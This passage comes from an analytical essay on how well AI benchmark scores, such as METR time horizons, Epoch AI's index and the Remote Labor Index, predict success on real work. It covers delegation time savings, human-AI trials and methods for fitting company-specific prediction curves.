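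The benchmark estimates are less certain. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from scores on Epoch AI's capability index to METR's horizons, not measured directly. A rough version of the conversion gives a much lower figure. GPT-5 has an index value of 150 and a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and the best model in the September 1 index data had a value of 162.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. METR's 50% horizons have been five to ten times as long as its 80% horizons, so the model's 80% horizon would be two to four hours.

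Horizons may have grown faster relative to the index since then, so the result of this calculation could be too low. But 26.7 hours also looks high compared with METR's reported finding in November that the newest models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 50% success on a 40-hour task, the 80% horizon would be between four and eight hours. With the same 12 minutes for OpenAI, Naam's factor of 33 implies about 6.6 hours, so it is a reasonable estimate. The factor of 133 probably exaggerates the difference.

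Even a measured horizon is imprecise at these lengths. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

The disagreement also looks larger in horizon ratios than in success rates. With an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a slope of 0.462, a model should complete 88% of tasks that take a person 2.8 hours. The higher estimate of 26.7 hours would give 95%. OpenAI measured 46%, about half the predicted rate. That is still a bad forecast, but the error is easier to interpret this way than as a horizon ratio of 33.

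### What could explain the difference

Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which was also the basis of Witkin's main objection to METR's tasks. He credits METR with trying to correct this in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Training adds to the problem because, as Newsroom America reports, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

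A stricter standard of success could explain most of the gap. After adjusting for strict reviewers, METR put maintainers' acceptance rate at about 55% for AI patches that had passed automatic tests. If the same rate applied here, the predicted 88% would fall to 48%, close to OpenAI's 46%. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI used a classifier rather than a panel of maintainers.

The two sets of human times may also be for different kinds of people, which matters because METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on some issues than the newcomers it had hired. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, a task listed at 12 minutes could take one of METR's newcomers 1 to 3.6 hours. Naam's factor of 33 would then shrink to between two and seven.

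In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections to his comparison, including that Epoch AI's index might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The first is fair, given how much the result depends on converting the index into hours. On the second, Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures. He criticizes Anthropic for not releasing them, and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a study of how much Claude speeds up the company's research.

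The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, which shortens the 80% horizon in particular. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the delegated tasks, because the necessary data doesn't exist or the idea was never going to work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. This doubles the required log-odds from 1.386 to 2.77. With a slope of 0.462, the 80% horizon becomes eight times shorter, while the 50% horizon becomes only 1.7 times shorter.

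The shorter horizon is still the right one for a researcher deciding what to delegate, because researchers often can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible. But the agent's limitations don't explain the whole gap between this horizon and one from a benchmark whose designers try to remove impossible tasks. The three explanations together would more than account for the gap, so they can't all apply in full.

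Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This conclusion also depends on the choice of 80%. Lines through the March and October figures give 80% horizons of about 13 and 16 minutes, a rise of only 30%. The same lines give 50% horizons of 51 minutes and more than two hours, which is a doubling about every five months. That is faster than METR's original seven-month trend but slower than the recent one. Estimating the 50% horizon also requires less extrapolation from the data.

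Naam is right that we shouldn't read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work that can be handed to an agent, but his evidence that progress on real work is slow is much weaker.

### Text tasks judged by workers

OpenAI's tasks come from one unusual workplace. A much broader 2026 study covered more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor system that describes the work done in each occupation. The tasks were text-based and could in principle be done by a language model, and experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

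The models' success rate fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.462, a model with a 70% chance of success on one task would have only a 33% chance on a task ten times as long. In log-odds, METR's slope is at least five times as steep as this decline.

Time horizons aren't useful when the curve is this flat. If success is 70% at 1.5 hours and falls by 6.5 points for each tenfold increase in length near that point, a logistic curve gives an 80% horizon of little more than a minute and a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 hours. Neither figure describes the models sensibly. Nearly all the variation in success must come from something other than length.

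The choice of tasks is one likely reason. Long jobs often involve meetings, physical objects, or files that a text model can't open, and a study of text-based tasks leaves these jobs out. Suppose models succeed on 65% of text-based ten-hour tasks but only 10% of the others. If there were equal numbers of each, including both would lower the success rate to 37.5%. If the excluded tasks are rarer among short jobs, leaving them out flattens the curve.

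A lenient standard of success can also make success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. The study's projections are for work of "minimally sufficient" quality, which can tolerate a few mistakes, whereas a single bug may be enough to fail a programming task. Suppose a model gets each part of a ten-part document right with 95% probability. It gets all ten right 60% of the time and at least eight right 99% of the time. With 20 parts, the chance of a perfect result drops to 36%, but the chance of getting at least 16 right is still over 99%.

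Combining occupations can make success rates seem to fall less with task length than they do within each occupation. In an invented example, models succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of ten-hour tasks in marketing, but on 60% and 40% in law. If 30% of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the ten-hour tasks come from marketing, the combined success rate falls only from 69% to 64%, although it falls by 20 points in both fields. The mix of occupations in real data may also vary with task length. Errors in the human completion times would flatten the curve further, as they do on METR's tasks.

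A company that writes reports should therefore use a different slope from one that writes software. The flat curve may be right for self-contained writing that only has to be good enough, but it gives little reason to expect that a model can carry out a month-long project.

The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, if recent trends continue. Extending the rise in log-odds on the 1.5-hour tasks gives about 92% by early 2030, which is within that range. The projection is for minimally sufficient work, and many clients expect better.

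### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, sets a much higher standard. It uses 240 real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent attempts each project, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

Such a low rate would have been hard to predict from benchmark scores at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, passed the automatic tests on 63 of the 95 programming tasks in METR's study of maintainers. In the same year, models reached more than 70% on the text tasks that workers judged. Length can't explain the difference between 70% and 2.5%, because even with METR's steeper slope, each project would have to take a person about 1,300 hours, far longer than an ordinary freelance job. Most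 of the difference must come from the stricter standard and the kinds of work.

The index then rose very quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The odds of success had increased 27-fold in 13 months. Other measures of real work changed at quite different rates:

| Measure | Period | Change in success (%) | Growth in odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
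| Text tasks of 1.5 hours | Q2 2024 to Q3 2025 | 60 to 70 | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23 to 46 | 6-fold |
| OpenAI tasks of 4 to 8 hours | March to October 2026 | 13 to 35 | 9-fold |
| Freelance projects, best agent | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5 to 41.3 | 21-fold |

The periods differ, and changes in delegation affect OpenAI's figures. But Epoch AI's capability index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, so faster progress in the models is unlikely to explain a range from 1.4 to 21. A year's gain on a benchmark evidently raises the log-odds of success much more on some work than on other work. This contradicts the simplest conversion's assumption that a better model has the same log-odds advantage on every task.

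### Rank and gap on the same models

Anthropic also reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 20 points below Fable 5.2. If all three models attempted all 240 projects, the sampling error on that gap is about four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and published it to promote its own model, and the effort setting could also matter.

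*Humanity's First Exam*, the set of questions that are easy for people, tested the same three models. The gaps are strikingly different:

| Comparison | Gap on the exam, single try (points) | Gap on freelance projects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | about 20 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra | −3.4 | about 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | about 0 |

The ceiling effect explains some of this mismatch between exam and project results, but the mismatch remains when the scores are converted to log-odds. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 1.07 in log-odds on the exam, yet the two do equally well on the freelance projects. Fable leads Opus 5.5 by 0.31 on the exam, the same as the gap between models that score 70% and 76%, but by 0.97 on the projects, about three times as much.

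Epoch AI's broader index ranked the models better than the exam, whose easy questions are an odd test of freelance ability. The index put GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 close together in October, and they tied on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2, which leads on those projects, was one of the two models at the top of the index in November, when Epoch AI tested models on its own work.

The size of the lead is harder to predict. A logistic curve relating index values to success on the freelance projects could be fitted through two points. In October 2025, the best models had index values around GPT-5's 150, and the best agent scored 2.5%. Astra, with a value of 166, scored about 21%. On this curve, the log-odds of success rise by 0.15 per index point. If Fable 5.2 were two points above Astra, the curve would predict a score of 26%, but it actually scored 41.3%. Matching that score would take a lead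 of almost seven points, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

Fable's result also gives a rough estimate of how much the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead could explain. If the 0.97 lead in log-odds carried over to the tasks in Naam's comparison, the horizon would be about four times as long, which is a large advantage but only a small part of a 33-fold difference.

The five models in METR's study of maintainers can also be ranked in two ways, by the number of tasks they passed and by the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. With only five models, chance could easily produce a value like this, so the study can't show whether small differences in benchmark rank correspond to differences in maintainers' decisions.

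Rank is more dependable when the models are further apart. Success rates rose substantially on the text tasks, the delegated research and the freelance projects as newer models replaced older ones. A buyer can reasonably expect a model a year ahead on a broad index to do better on most real work. For models released within a few months of each other, the order may depend on the kind of work. Even when the benchmark order is correct, a lead of a few points can correspond to anything from no advantage to twice as many finished jobs.

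## From completed tasks to results in use

A model that completes more tasks does not save its user proportionally more time, because the user still has to write the request, check the result and deal with failures. One unnoticed error can also do more harm than the whole task was worth.

### When delegating a task saves time

Suppose a task takes a person H hours alone, while writing the request and reviewing the AI's work takes R hours. The model succeeds with probability p, the reviewer recognizes every failure, and the person redoes each failed task from scratch. The average time per task is then

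R + (1 − p) × H

Suppose a person takes H hours to do a task and R hours to review a model's attempt, and does the task themselves if the attempt fails. Delegating then saves time on average when the model's probability of success, p, is greater than R/H. For a four-hour task that takes one hour to review, the threshold is 25%, so even a model that usually fails can be worth using. The average time is 2.2 hours with a model that succeeds 70% of the time and 1.96 hours with one that succeeds 76% of the time, a difference of about 14 minutes per task.

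Because of review time, even a perfect model couldn't make this work more than four times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares models with industry experts on realistic work tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes per task, and reviewing a result takes 109. GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes, some 90 times as fast as the expert, and graders rate the draft better than the expert's work 39% of the time. The work would go only 1.12 times as fast if the expert redid all the other drafts, and 3.56 times as fast if none of them needed changes. The real speedup depends mostly on how much work it takes to fix that other 61%.

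When failures are easy to fix, a model is more useful, but a higher score adds less. Suppose every failure on the four-hour task took a third of the full time to fix, roughly the share needed for the unmergeable patches in METR's 2025 study. The task would then take an average of 1.4 hours with the 70% model instead of 2.2, and using the 76% model would save only about five minutes more.

People also choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the easier half of someone's tasks and 10% of the harder half. Delegating everything saves an average of one hour per task, but delegating only the easier half raises the average across all tasks to 1.3 hours. A new model that succeeds on 22% of the harder half, and does equally well on the easier half, scores six points higher overall. It saves this person no additional time, because 22% is below the 25% threshold at which delegating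 a task starts to save time.

### Errors that review misses

Now suppose the reviewer misses a share m of the failures, and each missed failure later costs C hours. The average time becomes

R + (1 − p) × ((1 − m) × H + m × C)

If the reviewer misses one failure in ten and each costs 100 hours, the four-hour task looks quite different:

| Success rate (%) | Hours per task, perfect review | Hours per task, review misses 10% of failures |
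|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 70 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 76 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 90 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The threshold rises from 25% to 78%, so neither the 70% model nor the 76% model is worth using. With the 70% model, only 3% of tasks end in a missed error, but these errors add three hours per task when averaged over all tasks, more than reviewing and redoing combined. The score gap also makes a bigger difference, 49 minutes per task instead of 14.

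People make time-consuming mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to count them. If 3% of the person's own results contained an error that took up as much time, doing everything alone would take an average of seven hours per task, compared with 5.9 for delegating to the 70% model. The comparison depends on whether delegation adds errors. *Counting the Bandages* points out that GDPval's workflow assumes perfect review, so it doesn't measure the errors that reviewers miss.

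A better model may also make its reviewers less careful. If they missed 15% of the 76% model's failures instead of 10%, using it would take them 5.4 hours per task, more than using the weaker model. Some evidence suggests that people defer too much to AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed an experiment with 1,621 people, some of whom received fixed AI advice with explanations. Wherever the advice was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people working alone. They still benefited overall, but achieved only 21 to 38% of the gain possible if they had always known whether to use their own answer or the AI's.

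### What users tell the model, and what they do with the answer

A benchmark gives the model the whole task, whereas in real use the model gets only what the user thinks to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the effect of this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named possible conditions, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so these models are now more than two years old.

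When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 91 to 99% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 49 to 65% of the time. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between any model's users and the control group. GPT-4o alone scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 on choosing the right course of action, but its users showed no visible advantage.

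The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users named one in their final answers only about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

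Benchmark results did not predict these problems. On 236 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, the models mostly exceeded the 60% needed to pass. But their scores on a scenario's topic were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated users were not much more predictive. The simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results on individual scenarios did not predict those of real people.

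The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because it required only one correct condition and did not penalize wrong guesses. This favors long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap between models and users was much smaller for the choice of action, which allowed only one answer.

Decision-making may be difficult to share with an AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, which found that working with AI often fails to improve people's performance. The losses were larger when people made decisions than when they produced text or other open-ended content. *Counting the Bandages* lists a 2023 writing experiment by Noy and Zhang in which people took 40% less time with AI and earned grades 18% higher.

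### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2 to 39%. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025.

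Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on benchmarks. It passed the tests on 51 of the 95 SWE-bench tasks in METR's study of maintainers, and its 50% time horizon was about an hour. On the curve with a slope of 0.462, it would succeed on about 39% of two-hour tasks. Delegating such a task would save time if writing the request and reviewing the result took less than 46 minutes, or less than 23 minutes if the project's reviewers accepted only half of those successes. These developers also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help.

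But the developers didn't have to use AI, so they should have been able to avoid most of the slowdown by using it only where it helped. They didn't, because they misjudged its value. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

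The result is out of date for current models. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. GPT-5, released the month the follow-up began, had a time horizon 3.6 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Developers had also switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the models alone may not explain the change.

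The true savings were probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so their reported hours were unreliable.

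METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. That seems right, because if good models make people unwilling to work without them, the tasks that remain in a trial will increasingly understate the benefit.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5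 available for the last two weeks.

Models of that generation outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. But only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the study can't rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

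The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit on parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

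Help with one step adds little if people get stuck on another. In the control group, about 12% of participants who succeeded at cell culture also completed the other two core tasks. If that share had stayed the same with AI, the improvement in cell culture would have raised overall completion only from 6.6% to 8.3%. In the cloning task, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

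The results were very different for biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. Models can therefore help beginners a lot when the task resembles a benchmark. The physical work probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

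### Do people gain more from a better model?

These trials compare people with and without AI. To test how much a score gap affects people's results, researchers have to give different people different models, and only a few studies have done so.

The closest test is *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations between a person and a model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some people tried each question alone before asking the model, while others asked it immediately. A 25-point gap between the models working alone shrank to 5 points for people who tried the question first and 9 for those who didn't. If a six-point gap shrank in the same proportion, one or two points would remain.

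The gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank when people used the models. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored lower than the model did alone, partly because they described the questions less completely than a benchmark does, while people using Llama caught some of its mistakes. Accuracy on individual questions was also hard to predict. Even a formula that combined the model's accuracy alone with people's accuracy alone correlated at only 0.55 to 0.63 with their accuracy together.

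*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) compared models by how much they sped up 243 programmers, most of them students. The programmers had 35 minutes to solve short tasks, alone or with help from CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Models that scored higher on HumanEval generally saved more time, but not in proportion to their scores. The researchers found no significant difference in speed between users of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, though they added GPT-4o later and did not assign it at random.

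Merali used 13 models in each of two experiments, enough to estimate a trend. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 300 professional translators. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut their time by 12.3% and slightly improved their grades. The slower half of the translators saved 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. A second study with the same title (Merali, 2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 25 minutes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by 8%, or about two minutes. The separate estimate for computing power, 6% per tenfold increase, could be due to chance.

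Better models didn't improve the quality of the work. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI earned an average grade of 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI earned about 4.35 regardless of which model they had. The strongest models earned more than 6 on their own, so their users handed in worse work than the models' drafts.

| Comparison | Advantage of the models alone | Advantage for people using them |
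|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Llama-3.1-8b, MMLU questions | 25 points | 5 to 9 points |
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b, programming | 19% higher on HumanEval | 22.8% less time (2.8 to 38.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b, programming | 85% higher on HumanEval | 8.3% less time (11.2% more to 24.6% less) |
| Ten times the training compute, professional tasks | 0.51 grade points | No improvement in grade |

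The intervals for the two programming comparisons overlap, so they don't prove that users' gains shrink as models improve. But the table doesn't support the idea that those gains are proportional to benchmark gains either.

For current models, a two-point lead on Epoch AI's index represents less than two months of progress. If Merali's figure of 8% time saved per year of progress still holds, such a lead saves users roughly 1% of their time, or 15 seconds on a 25-minute task. This estimate is probably too low for work that agents can do from start to finish, because Merali's participants had only a chat window and limited tools.

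Results can depend more on who uses a model than on which model they use. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited. The people who gained most were good at getting answers out of a model, filtering them and checking them. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse than without AI. In the ChatBench data, Riedl and Weidmann likewise found that the people who did best alone weren't always the ones who did best with AI.

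### How benchmarks can understate usefulness

A benchmark measures what a model does alone, but a person can benefit from a model that is usually wrong. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of ChatBench, Llama-3.1-8b answered 39% of the questions correctly and people working alone answered 55.5%. With Llama's help, people improved by about 16 points, and they did better even on questions Llama couldn't solve alone. With GPT-4o, they improved by about 24 points. Some people changed a right answer to a wrong one, on an estimated 12.3% of questions with Llama and 8.6% with GPT-4o, but the gains outweighed these losses.

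The break-even calculation also assumes that somebody has to redo every failure, but often the task was optional. A researcher with a long list of possible experiments can drop the ones an agent fails to set up and try the next. Each finished task then takes R/p hours of the researcher's time, which is 1.4 hours for the 70% model if review takes one hour. That makes the researcher 2.8 times as productive as someone who spends four hours on each task, compared with 1.8 times if every failure has to be redone. Even the agents that succeeded without help on only 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks could save a lot of time this way if review was quick.

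Output at AI companies has risen sharply. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled Anthropic researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

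But more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, although they took longer to finish. The Anthropic figure compares different years without a control group, so it includes the effects of any other changes at the company.

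Company surveys are even less direct tests of score gaps. They can show how many companies use AI and whether managers think it has helped, but not how much a few more benchmark points help, because companies use several models at once and replace them often, and their profits also depend on prices and competitors. Managers may also misjudge the effect, as developers in METR's study did when they reported a 20% time saving from tools that had slowed them down.

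## Building and checking a conversion for one's own tasks

Chess programmers fit their curves to the results of finished games. A company can collect similar data by sampling jobs from its past work, having several models attempt each one, and grading every attempt.

Suppose a software company wants to know how often a model would fix its customers' bugs. It first has to define the tasks, such as "bugs that take one of our programmers less than a day", and the standard of success, such as "a reviewer accepts the fix without changes". It should write down both definitions before seeing any results, because people are tempted to be lenient with a model that nearly succeeds.

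The company then draws jobs at random from its records, including those its programmers gave up on. If it picks only tidy, memorable jobs, the success rate will apply only to jobs like those. For each job, it restores the files to their state before the fix and removes anything that gives away the solution. Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote which fix. The company also mixes in the original human fixes to check how strict the reviewers are, as in METR's study, where maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches.

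The sampled jobs also differ from future ones. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the rate on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates are often close, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it also depends on which questions were sampled. In tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The company needs the generalized figure, so once it has a few runs of each job, it should spend the rest of its budget on new jobs.

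### How many jobs it takes

If a model succeeds on 28 of 40 randomly chosen jobs, its estimated success rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. That range is precise enough to decide whether to use the model when the break-even success rate is 25%, but not to choose between two good models. At the same success rate, the interval narrows to 60–78% with 100 jobs and 65–74% with 400.

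Comparing models takes many more. If each model gets its own set of jobs, the number needed per model is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. For rates of 70% and 76%, n is about 850.

A paired design, in which both models attempt the same jobs, usually needs far fewer jobs. The table assumes that one model succeeds and the other fails on 16% of the jobs, which is roughly the rate among the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified.

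| True success rates (%) | Jobs per model, separate sets | Jobs in a shared set |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 73 | 3,550 | 1,390 |
| 70 and 76 | 850 | 350 |
| 70 and 82 | 195 | 85 |

A shared set needs fewer jobs because the two models tend to succeed on the same ones. If their successes were independent, the set would need about 860 jobs to tell a 70% success rate from 76%, although the company would still prepare only one set instead of two.

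### Fitting the curve

Success rates for the models already tested don't predict how the next one will do. For that, the company can fit one curve to all the results:

log-odds of success = a + b × benchmark ability − c × log2(hours) − d

Benchmark ability could be a model's score on Epoch AI's index. Hours are the time one of the company's programmers would need, and d is an extra difficulty for each type of work, such as database or interface bugs. Logistic regression finds the parameter values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. NIST demonstrates an extension, the generalized linear mixed model, which also gives each task its own difficulty. Without this, the regression would count five models' attempts at one hard job as evidence from five different jobs.

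Inputs that seem sensible may not be predictive. NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models.

A company that uses several scaffolds can include the scaffold as a variable in the curve. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) modeled an agent's ability as the model's ability plus the scaffold's. They estimated each task's difficulty from features such as a language model's rating of how much specialist knowledge the task requires. They tested the predictions on results that weren't used to fit the model, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

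| Left out of the fit | AUC, simple averages | AUC, fitted model | AUC, nothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings of known models and scaffolds, SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| A whole new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Predicting results on new tasks is therefore much harder than predicting how known parts will work together. The figures for new tasks also slightly overstate how well the method would predict real work, because the ratings drew on each task's tests and reference solution, which don't exist yet for a job nobody has done. When the ratings used only the task description, the AUC on new SWE-bench Verified tasks was 0.79.

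AUC measures only the ranking, so the company should also calculate a Brier score and check calibration. It should hold out whole projects rather than random jobs, since jobs from the same project resemble each other. It should also hold out whole models, preferably the newest, because it will need predictions for new models.

The precision of the estimated slope b depends mainly on how many models the company has tested. Testing five models on 1,000 jobs each gives only five points for fitting a line that relates success to ability. Like Stockfish's developers, the company also has to refit its curve when conditions change. Running one old model on the latest jobs is a simple way to check whether the work has become harder.

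### Starting from a benchmark forecast

The fitted curve can reduce the testing that a new model needs. Suppose it predicts a success rate of 70%, and its predictions for held-out models have typically been off by about 10 percentage points. As a Bayesian prior, this forecast is equivalent to results from 20 jobs (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² − 1), so the company can count it as 14 successes and 6 failures. If the model then succeeds on 28 of 40 real jobs, the combined total is 42 out of 60, and the 95% interval is 58–81%, compared with 55–82% from the 40 real jobs alone.

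That gain is modest, and it matters less as results come in. For new pairings of known models and scaffolds, Ge and colleagues found that a prior was about as accurate as results from 10 randomly chosen tasks. The prior's advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

A wrong prior does little harm if its weight is realistic. Suppose the model's true rate is 50%, and it succeeds on 20 of 40 jobs. A 70% prior worth 20 jobs pulls the estimate up to 57%, and the interval still includes 50%. But if the company gives the same prior the weight of 200 jobs, the estimate rises to 67% and the interval runs from 61% to 73%, which is narrower but excludes the true rate.

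One protection is to mix the confident prior with one that treats every success rate as equally likely, then reweight the two by how well each predicted the results. If both start with equal weight, the confident prior has about a fifth of the weight after 20 successes in 40 attempts, and the estimated success rate is 53%.

In a related use of priors, Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help*, had language models supply starting values for small statistical models. These values helped on six of 18 problems and hurt on four. Letting the data determine how much to trust them cut the harm from wrong values to about a quarter of its original size. A strict rule for accepting or rejecting priors let a harmful one through, and a weighted mixture was safer. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that priors from past runs can introduce hidden bias, and that Bayesian methods don't correct for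 a change in the tasks.

### Predicting success on a particular task

Two tasks of the same length can require different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates each task on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and several fields of knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more, using written descriptions of each level. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a task needs level 4 in social science and a model's ability on that scale is 2, the model will probably fail, even if it is very good at logic.

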